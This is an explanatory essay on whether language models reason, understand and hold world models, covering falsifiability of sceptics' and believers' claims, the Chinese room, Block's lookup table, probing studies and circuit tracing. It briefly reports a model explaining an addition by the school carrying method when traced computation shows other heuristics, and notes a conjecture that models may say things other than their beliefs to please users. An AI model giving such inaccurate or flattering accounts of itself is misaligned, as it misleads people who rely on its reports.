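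ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions. In an interview with Fast Company Middle East, *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, Chollet said that models struggled with the games because they rely on memorisation and have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time". Models have since become much better at these games. But in the same interview, he spoke of solving them "the right way", without brute force or training on millions of games. That condition follows from his definition, but outsiders can't check whether a model meets it unless developers disclose what they trained on. He also said in advance that even a near-perfect score would not amount to human-level intelligence, because each game takes only minutes to learn and people go on learning for decades.

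### Long answers and large puzzles

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, blamed the way models generate text. In talks from 2023 he argued that every token carries some risk of making the answer wrong, and that these risks compound, so a long answer is almost sure to be wrong. He said fixing this would require a major redesign. The argument applies to every system that writes one token at a time, including reasoning models. But LeCun gave no figure for the risk, and if it is small enough, an answer of any given length will probably be right. He also assumed that a model cannot notice a mistake and recover.

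LeCun has since focused more on what text leaves out about the physical world. He left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company working on systems that predict the consequences of actions, and he regards language models as useful but a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. This is a forecast about a whole line of research, so it is hard to say what a model could do to refute it, short of reaching human level.

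Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), part of a group at Apple around Mehrdad Farajtabar, based their claim on the Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg in between, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 and eight need 255, but the procedure stays the same. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models lack "generalizable" problem-solving for planning tasks, because accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a puzzle size that depended on the model. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead authors, told Marcus that he based the argument on the models' written thoughts, which in his view showed a process that was "not logical and intelligent", and not on a claim that people have no such limits.

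The paper specifies the puzzles and the models it tested, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its only statement about later models is that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Apple did not make its researchers available to the magazine.

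### Words that take away the risk

Marcus has made dated forecasts and bets about particular tasks, but none of these general claims has a deadline, and several contain a word that makes them much harder to refute.

"Reliably" is the most reasonable of these words. An essay in Communications of the ACM says that a trained network "will always fail" at arithmetic outside its data, and that it cannot do such arithmetic "correctly and reliably". A few right answers would refute the first statement, but a network could score 90% and still be unreliable. Marcus has good reason to want reliability from anything that runs infrastructure, but testing for it requires a specific error rate. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below one in ten, a model has to get 29 randomly chosen questions right in a row. For an error rate below one in a thousand, it needs about 3,000.

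The word "truly" makes the claim even harder to test. In the subtitle of *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) writes that however much data developers use, models "still don't truly understand multiplication". The article itself sets an excellent standard, under which the only correct answer to 47,323 × 19,223 is 909,690,029 and close answers get no credit. A model could meet that standard every time and the subtitle could still be correct, because Marcus doesn't say what true understanding requires beyond right answers.

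Restricting a claim to pure language models is legitimate as long as success by such a model would count against it. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) limit their argument to models that work by completing text. They write that these models propose explanations but "do not genuinely validate them", unless other systems help, "which only proves the point". On their account, then, a model that succeeds with help from another system confirms their view, and if a model succeeds without help, they can still question whether the validation was genuine.

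Marcus's comments on recent mathematics raise the same difficulty. After OpenAI released many new results in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that the system could be a step towards artificial general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean, a program that checks proofs, but OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell which. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, attributed the proof partly to Alpöge's guidance over several months and partly to Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics.

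Marcus had called for hybrid systems for years before the proof, so he did not invent this distinction to explain it away. He also says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields. But if Lean makes the system a hybrid, its successes can't count against his view of networks alone. A better test of that view is the unit distance problem in geometry, which an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean had helped, Bubeck replied that the model reasons as a person would, and that people don't reason using Lean.

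### A version that could fail

"Models cannot reason outside their training distribution" doesn't yet rule out any particular result. Here is a version that does, using addition with shuffled digits. A prompt gives each of the ten digits a new value, so that 7 might mean 2 and 2 might mean 9, and asks for the sum of two 20-digit numbers in the new notation. The claim becomes:

*Take any language model that gets at least 95% of such sums right in ordinary digits. It will get fewer than half right when all ten digits have new values, even if it may write out its steps, as long as it cannot run code.*

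Testing the claim requires first choosing how to measure distance from the training data. Here the measure is the number of digits given a new value, which the experimenter knows before seeing any score. There are 1,334,961 ways to reassign all ten, so a random choice is very unlikely to be one the model was trained on. If "outside the distribution" means wherever the model fails, the claim can't be wrong. Shojaee and colleagues ran into this problem when a model solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. They suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, and conceded that it is hard to say which puzzle is harder for a model without knowing its training data. They may well be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the failure. Marcus avoided the problem in 1998 by choosing the training data himself,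 though he could study only tiny networks this way. A sceptic might object that shuffled digits are a simple code and that the web is full of codes, which is a fair reason to choose a different task if the sceptic gives it before the test.

The second choice is the score that counts as failure. If any drop counted, the result would almost always favour the sceptic, since people also make more mistakes with unfamiliar digits. A threshold of half is arbitrary, but a system that had learned how to add should score well above it, and one that relied on familiar sums should score far below. The ordinary sums are equally long, so a low score on the shuffled ones can't be due to length alone.

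Finally, the claim has to specify which systems it covers. A model that is allowed to run code could translate the digits with a short program. A model that has to answer without writing any steps faces a task most people would fail. The claim also covers "any language model", including future ones, so a single model that gets 150 out of 200 shuffled sums right would refute it. If it covered only the models on sale today, next year's model could get every sum right without refuting it.

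## The view that models do reason and understand, and the view that the question is badly put

Some prominent researchers think that language models do reason and, to some degree, understand. They too can be vague about which result would prove them wrong. Others think the dispute can't be settled until someone defines "understand", and a few have tried to define it precisely enough to test.

### Predicting well enough to need understanding

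The best-known argument for understanding comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. People who dismiss chatbots often call them glorified autocomplete, after the phone feature that guesses the next word. The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes Hinton's answer in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023). Hinton accepts the label but thinks critics haven't considered what a really good autocomplete would have to do: "If you want to be really good, you have to understand what's being said." In his view, training a network to predict well forces it to understand. In remarks reported by R&D World, he called the idea that models store text and paste pieces of it together "nonsense".

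Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly argue that a network trained only to predict words may come to represent the world because doing so helps it predict. For example, some grasp of physics makes it easier to guess the next word of a physics textbook. They compare training with natural selection. Toads have internal states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states caught more flies. Training similarly keeps whatever settings reduce prediction error.

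Gelman disagreed with Hinton, writing that he spends a lot of his time in research meetings doing "glorified autocomplete" like a chatbot. If an expert can make apt remarks that way, such remarks are weak evidence of thought.

Hinton's argument also has a gap, because training rewards good prediction on average. The usual penalty for each token is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose one token in 1,000 is predictable only to someone who follows the reasoning, and the model gives the right token there a probability of 10% instead of nearly 100%. The penalty for that token is ln 10, or about 2.3, which adds only 0.0023 to the average. If the average penalty is about 2, failing to follow the reasoning raises it by roughly 0.1%. The model could therefore be very good at prediction and still fail where understanding matters most. Reinforcement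 learning can put much more pressure on a model to get those tokens right, but Hinton's argument is about prediction.

### Reasoning as something a system does

In March 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, debated Emily Bender at the Computer History Museum in California. He took the "yes" side on whether language models really understand. According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), he said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" and that benchmarks track progress but don't show understanding. In his view, people can judge understanding only by talking with a system and probing how deep it can go. He called understanding a continuum and suggested asking whether a chatbot had helped you understand more things rather than whether it understood them itself.

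Bender answered that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, including open training data. She said that sensible output shows only how closely a system models the text it learned from. So the two debaters disagreed about understanding, but no benchmark score could have counted against either position.

The philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie make a narrower claim in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026). They grant that "stochastic parrots" suited early language models, and that even reasoning models lack understanding and common sense. But they argue that the label doesn't fit reasoning models, which write out steps, test them, correct some of their mistakes and learn from their own output. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they argue that it can be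 "purely behavioral". Children learn to reason partly by copying others, and adults use rules of thumb they couldn't justify. Kempt and Lavie think simulated reasoning is real reasoning in the way that a simulated calculation gives a real sum, whereas a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

On this definition, it is fairly easy to show that models reason, because they solve problems. A sceptic could still point to the words "one's own" and say that the capacity belongs to the people who wrote the training text.

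### Functionalism and the Chinese room

Many arguments for machine understanding rest on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. Pain, for instance, is whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature wince and want relief. This definition doesn't require neurons, so a computer could believe that it is raining if reports of rain put it in a state that combined with its other states to produce advice about umbrellas. Besides the right behaviour, functionalism requires internal states that interact in the right way, so functionalists have a reason to look inside a network that people who define understanding purely by behaviour don't have.

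In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) lists three claims that can't all be true: anything that passes the Turing test can think, current models pass it, and current models are stochastic parrots that don't think. Two famous thought experiments are objections to the first claim.

John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in slips of Chinese writing, and the rules tell him which characters to copy onto the slips he passes back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Many people reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could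 memorise the rules and work outdoors, and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The room resembles Bender and Koller's octopus, but they expected the octopus's replies to reveal its lack of understanding when the bear arrived. Searle stipulates that the room's replies never do, so no answer from a machine could refute him. Examining the inside of a computer couldn't refute him either, because anything researchers found there would be more symbol manipulation. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), calls Searle's premise an article of faith that is "too woolly to argue against".

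### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a much simpler machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers picks out all those in which the second person's replies are sensible, perhaps the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, and records them on tape.

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
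2. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.
4. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, and would have done so if the judge had typed something else. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever reply. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The games look brilliant, but the person relaying the moves contributes nothing to them.

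Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, but he doesn't require the system to work as people do. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but processed information differently.

As with the Chinese room, good behaviour can't refute Block's argument, because his machine behaves perfectly. But inspecting a particular system can show whether it is a lookup table, and a transformer isn't one. Block is less clear about what intelligence does require. He says it needs a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more. A sceptic could therefore dismiss whatever researchers find in a network as not rich enough.

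McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the verdict about the toaster. He points out that nobody has to write the table by hand. If someone had a program that modelled a human mind, other software could work out its responses to every possible input in advance and store them. The table would then be a faster version of the original program, and McDermott sees no good reason to call the program intelligent but not the table.

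### A table too big for the universe

The obvious complaint about Block's machine is its size. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how large it would have to be. People speak about 200 words a minute, and at a conservative estimate each word carries about 5 bits of information, which comes to 16.7 bits a second. There are therefore about 2^(16.7t) possible conversations lasting t seconds. For an hour, this is a number with more than 18,000 digits. A store that holds N bits runs out after

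t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber imagined a memory store 13.8 billion light years across, with one bit in every cube whose sides are a Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. It would hold about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, enough for 37 seconds of conversation. Most of that store would be too far away for a signal to arrive in time, which cuts the limit to 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre would hold enough for less than six seconds of conversation.

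A machine that can talk sensibly for an hour must therefore work out its replies from something far smaller than a list of them. In 2007, Shieber proposed building this requirement into the test. On his "compact conception", a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The laws of physics guarantee that any real machine that can keep talking sensibly for long enough meets the second condition. Behaviour can then provide evidence about mechanism, which Block thought it couldn't.

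The same reasoning applies to smaller tasks, such as addition. There are nearly 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a model that correctly adds randomly chosen pairs can't have memorised all the answers. It must be using some procedure, although that might be a patchwork of partial rules.

But few sceptics think that language models are tables of whole conversations, and a system that recombines smaller pieces can be very compact. Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s imitated a psychiatrist with about 200 lines of code. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But the program rarely fooled people for long if they were looking for its limits. So compactness is good evidence of a general procedure only when the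 system also does well on a wide range of demanding questions. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open that some other argument might defeat the Turing test.

### What would make believers withdraw

Hinton says that a *really good* predictor must understand. If a model fails a comprehension test, he can reply that it doesn't predict well enough yet. To make the argument testable, he would have to specify how well a network must predict and what any network that does so must contain. For example, he might say that any network that predicts physics texts as well as physicists do will have internal states that track mass and force. Bubeck's remark about the eye of the beholder can't be proved wrong, since two beholders who disagree could both be right.

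Supporters often say that a missing ability will come with scale. Some of these predictions have been right, and anyone who said in 2019 that larger models would manage the sum GPT-2 got wrong was correct. But the claim can't be refuted if someone repeats it after each failure without giving a size, a date or a score. The meaning of "scale" has also broadened. It can now mean a larger network, more text, more reinforcement learning or longer written reasoning, so a success from any of these can be counted as confirming the prediction.

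Another common defence is that the tester prompted the model badly. This is often true, but it also lets people keep trying prompts until one works. Suppose a model that can't do a task has a 5% chance of passing a short test by luck. If the results are independent, someone who tries ten prompts has a 40% chance of at least one pass. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt using one set of questions and scoring the model on another. Sceptics who try ten prompts and publish the worst result should do the same.

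To their credit, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the evidence that worries them most, which is that small changes in wording can change what a model says. This makes it hard to attribute stable beliefs and goals to the model. They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model might have stable beliefs but say something else to please the user. Either reply might be correct, but together they could explain away almost any inconsistency. Goldstein and Levinstein call for experiments on how stable models' plans are across prompts, and consider it unsettled whether models have beliefs and desires. Kempt and Lavie concede that machine reasoning is brittle, but they find it odd to ask reasoning models "still in their infancy" to solve problems that most people couldn't solve without mistakes. Their objection is fair for hard problems but doesn't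 excuse mistakes on easy ones.

A theory by the computer scientists Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, described in Quanta Magazine, is easier to prove wrong. In their theory, each piece of text requires certain skills, such as detecting irony or dividing two numbers. The theory implies that larger models will be better at combining skills, even in combinations that are missing from the training text. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four skills out of 1,000, so a tester who picks four at random will usually get a combination that few people have ever written about. If larger models were no better than small ones at using such combinations, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

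Someone who thinks models have learned to add should also be willing to predict a result on the shuffled-digit test, for example that a model scoring 95% on ordinary sums will score at least 80% when the digits have new values. A score of 30% would then count against the believer, and a score of 90% against the sceptic.

### Defining the word first

Alan Turing wanted to avoid this argument, so in 1950 he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a machine could pass his test. Shieber notes that philosophers went on asking whether the test was a good definition of intelligence. Rapaport sides with Turing, and argues that whether people take a model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is, because they will act on what the model tells them.

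Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, keep the word but define it. They complain that sceptics rely on vague terms, such as "semantics", and simply assert that understanding requires them. They also observe that nobody just understands. People understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. Their definition has three parts:

- **A scope.** This is a set of questions, with a probability of drawing each one. It should include natural rewordings.
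- **A score from 0 to 1 for each answer.** An answer that scores 0 is ridiculous. "I don't know" is an excellent answer to whether P equals NP, a famous open problem, and a terrible answer to 1 + 1.
- **Two thresholds.** The average score over the whole scope must reach a passing grade, such as 0.7, and the probability of a ridiculous answer must stay below a very low limit.

One way to set the limit is to require a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer. If r is the probability of a ridiculous answer to any one question, then (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ ≥ 0.95, so r can be at most about 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

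Nobody can ask a model every question in a large scope, but a random sample can bound its error rate. If the model gives no ridiculous answers to n randomly chosen questions, the 95% upper bound on its rate of ridiculous answers, r, is the solution to (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. A thousand questions without a ridiculous answer therefore show only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which is not good enough here.

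Suppose a housing charity wants to know whether a model understands tenancy law. It sets a passing grade of 0.7 and a limit of 0.05% on ridiculous answers, and the model averages 0.9. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's formulas give these verdicts:

| Questions | Ridiculous answers | True average is at least | True rate of ridiculous answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.875 | at most 0.30% | Undecided |
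| 10,000 | 0 | 0.892 | at most 0.03% | Understands |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.892 | at most 0.09% | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.875 | at least 0.37% | Does not understand |

A thousand questions are more than enough to estimate the average score. Almost all the cost comes from ruling out rare absurd answers. If an expert charges $10 to mark each answer, 10,000 answers cost $100,000, and the charity would have to pay again to test the next model.

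Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest asking for explanations to make testing more efficient. If half the questions are about multiplication and the model explains its procedure for multiplying, the tester can check that procedure once and use the whole sample for the other half. This assumes that the model follows its stated procedure every time. Kambhampati's finding that wrong written steps can lead to right answers is a reason to doubt that. The assumption is much safer if the explanation is a program that the tester can run.

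In 2024 they concluded that language models did not understand any nontrivial domain. One of their examples was a ChatGPT session from November 2023 about three overlapping events. ChatGPT was asked which of two events had started first. The information given wasn't enough to tell, but ChatGPT gave wrong answers with bogus explanations. They said such failures were not rare, but one old session is weak evidence about current models, and it isn't the random sample their method requires.

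Under Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, Block's table would understand everything it could discuss, if anyone could build it. They accept that a concept's meaning lies entirely in its practical consequences, so they see no point in looking for a deeper kind of understanding inside the machine. Searle and Block would reject the definition for this reason. The charity can still find out whether the model gives good answers about tenancy law, which is probably what it wanted to know.

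Another option is to judge models' abilities separately rather than cover them all with a single word. The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, finds models useful for suggesting approaches, producing counterexamples and proving things, although he checks their arguments himself. He is much less impressed by their mathematical writing, which can spend paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point in a turn of phrase. He has seen little evidence that they can build a theory over time or decide which results a paper should focus on. He can make each of these judgements without deciding whether the model understands mathematics, and each could change with the next model.

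## Whether models represent the world their text describes

In 2021, Bender and colleagues denied that a language model's text rests on "any model of the world". If that is a claim about what happens inside a network, researchers can test it by looking inside, once they have decided what counts as a world model. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers trained on board games, researchers who study the insides of networks largely agree that a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. For written chess games, that state is the position of the pieces. This definition doesn't require the network to simulate what happens next, although researchers who build game-playing programs often use "world model" to mean something that does.

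### Reading a network's activity

Experimenters usually use a probe to test whether a network represents the world its text describes, for example whether it keeps track of a game board.

1. Run the network on many games, and note for each one whether, say, square E6 holds a black disc.
2. After each game, save the list of numbers that the network has computed at one position in one layer.
3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict what is on E6 from those numbers.
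4. Test the probe on games it did not train on.

A linear probe only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, while a nonlinear probe is a small network that can compute much more complicated things. If the activity of the network being studied records only the moves so far, a powerful probe might work out the state of the board itself, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network had represented the board.

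Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on random labels. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then gave every word a random label and kept it wherever the word occurred, so a probe should be able to learn the labels only by memorising them. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high score on parts of speech was weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

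*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether this control, which uses random labels, isolates the probe's contribution, because one kind of probe scored 74% on them even though another test had suggested that it learned little by itself. Researchers therefore also use other controls, such as training the same probe on an untrained network, or shuffling the right answers among the examples, as *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did when probing for geography.

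Some confounds are harder to spot. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning would correct a wrong answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting a state's position in the chain. The researchers therefore compared each probe with a control trained on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 probes did better than their controls, on average by 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

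### Why changing the activity is better evidence

Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe detects, because information can be present in the network's activations without affecting its output.

To test whether the network uses its record of the board, researchers alter its internal activity so that the probe reads a different board, then check which moves the network predicts. If it doesn't use the record, the predicted moves should stay the same. If the edit merely damages the network, the predictions should get worse in no particular way. But if the network uses the record, it should predict moves that are legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal before. Researchers can list those moves before running the test, and someone who thinks the network has only learned which moves tend to follow which has no reason to expect them.

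### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran this test on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of squares, such as D6 or E3, and trained a small transformer to predict the next square. They never gave the transformer the board or the rules. The list doesn't directly give the colour of each disc, because a disc can flip several times during a game.

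"Emergent World Representations" (Li et al., 2022) describes a GPT model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another version without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

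Linear probes trained to classify squares as black, white or empty were wrong on at least 20% of them. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. The same kind of nonlinear probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't simply working out the board from traces of the moves.

Li and colleagues then changed one square at a time by adjusting the network's activity in small steps until the probe read, for instance, a black disc instead of a white one. They repeated this in the later layers, which would otherwise have used unedited information. For each of 1,000 positions, they counted the legal moves the network missed and the illegal ones it predicted, judged by the edited board. The network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it.

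Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors on those boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the best result in the paper because the network can't have memorised what follows from an impossible position, yet it predicted moves that would be legal there.

The nonlinear probe left some doubt about whether the network or the probe was working out the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed that doubt by training linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The network had been recording the board relative to the player about to move, so its labels for the two colours swapped every turn. A linear probe is too simple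 to work out an Othello board from a list of moves, so the network must have done most of that computation.

Nanda and colleagues also used a simpler edit, adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own. This left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 with no edit. They also found that the network didn't rely only on the board. From about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. It may have a shortcut for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. But edits to the board still worked late in the game.

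In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and repeated the test. They reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout. Researchers have found similar representations in networks trained on chess. These results are strong evidence that learning to predict a sequence can lead a model to represent the state behind it. But ordinary text describes a much messier world than Othello, which has 64 squares and rules without exceptions.

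### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama 2, a family of models that Meta trained on ordinary text, represents where places are. They gave the models tens of thousands of place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity at the end of its name. They did the same for the years when historical figures died and when songs, books and films came out.

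Each probe's score is its R², the share of the variation that its predictions account for, where 1 is perfect. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for historical figures and 0.89 for songs, books and films. It was only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a probe could score well even if the network stored only which country each place is in. The probe could learn where each country lies and put every French town in the middle of France. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training and then had it locate places there. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Chance would give 0.5, and lower is better. For the largest model, the figure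 was 0.07 normally and 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. This is much better than chance, but Gurnee and Tegmark called it only weak evidence that the network has coordinates of its own. For dates, leaving out a century raised the figure only from 0.115 to 0.119.

They also did a small intervention on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, where they found a single unit whose activity tracked release dates. They gave the model text saying that a famous work "was written in 19" and held the unit at different values. This changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book, so the model was using that unit, at least for this prompt. There is less evidence that the model uses the map, because reading coordinates from a network doesn't show that the network uses them to give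 directions.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that looks for curved arrangements instead of straight lines. The probe found them for both dates and American places in the same small Llama 2 model. Outsiders can do such experiments only on models whose internals are public, which excludes the leading commercial models, so most of the evidence comes from small or older ones.

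### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

In 2025, Anthropic researchers published experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models from the year before. They used a method called circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the network with a more readable approximation made of features. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something recognisable, such as a particular word or a range of numbers. The researchers traced how features influenced one another as the model produced an answer, then tested the result by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

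The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", became active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or added a different one, the model wrote a different line. This refutes the claim that a system trained to predict the next word can never prepare for a later one. But the experiment only shows planning within one line of verse. It doesn't show whether the model keeps track of the things its text describes, such as rabbits.

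The same researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One route through the network approximated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate that narrows the sum to ten candidates is enough. If the estimate is off but the last digit is right, the answer will be wrong by a multiple of ten.

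Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar view of arithmetic in other language models, calling it a "bag of heuristics". They looked for the units that matter most when a model does a sum. According to van Duijn and colleagues' summary, Nikankin's team found many local representations that each handle a narrow numerical pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range. Enough of these representations together favour the right answer, although none of them performs addition.

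Sceptics can fairly call this pattern matching, but the patterns concern quantities rather than strings of text, and the model can combine them to solve sums it has never read. A small set of rules can cover all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so longer numbers are a better test. A model that relies on such rules should begin to fail at some length, with errors clustered where the rules meet, whereas one that had learned to carry would keep getting sums right for as long as it had room to work. Someone who holds the heuristics account can therefore predict which mistakes a model will make.

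### A street map with impossible streets

The strongest evidence against world models comes from tests of whether a model's knowledge is consistent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, with its 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east", and trained the models to predict the next direction. One model was trained on the shortest routes between places where taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

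All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

Vafa and colleagues explain why legal next moves are weak evidence that a model represents the board. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, where play continues until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

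They wanted a test that such a program would fail, and based it on a theorem about machines with a finite number of states. If two states really differ, some sequence of moves, possibly a long one, is legal from one and illegal from the other. This gives two requirements. After two routes to the same intersection, on trips with the same final destination, a model should accept the same continuations (compression). After routes to two different places, it should accept, from each place, the continuations that are legal there but not from the other (distinction).

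| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tried to reconstruct a map from each model's directions. Even the map from the model trained on random routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct directions at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those directions was much closer to the real Manhattan.

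These faults mattered when the models had to take detours. When the researchers replaced a random 1% of turns with the legal turn the model had ranked lowest, the model trained on shortest routes reached its destination by a valid route 66% of the time, down from 99% without detours. When they replaced 10% of its turns, it succeeded 6% of the time. The model trained on random routes still completed about half of its journeys when they replaced three-quarters of its turns.

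So a probe can find the right intersection inside a network that doesn't have a usable map, which is a serious reason to doubt any claim that relies on probes alone.

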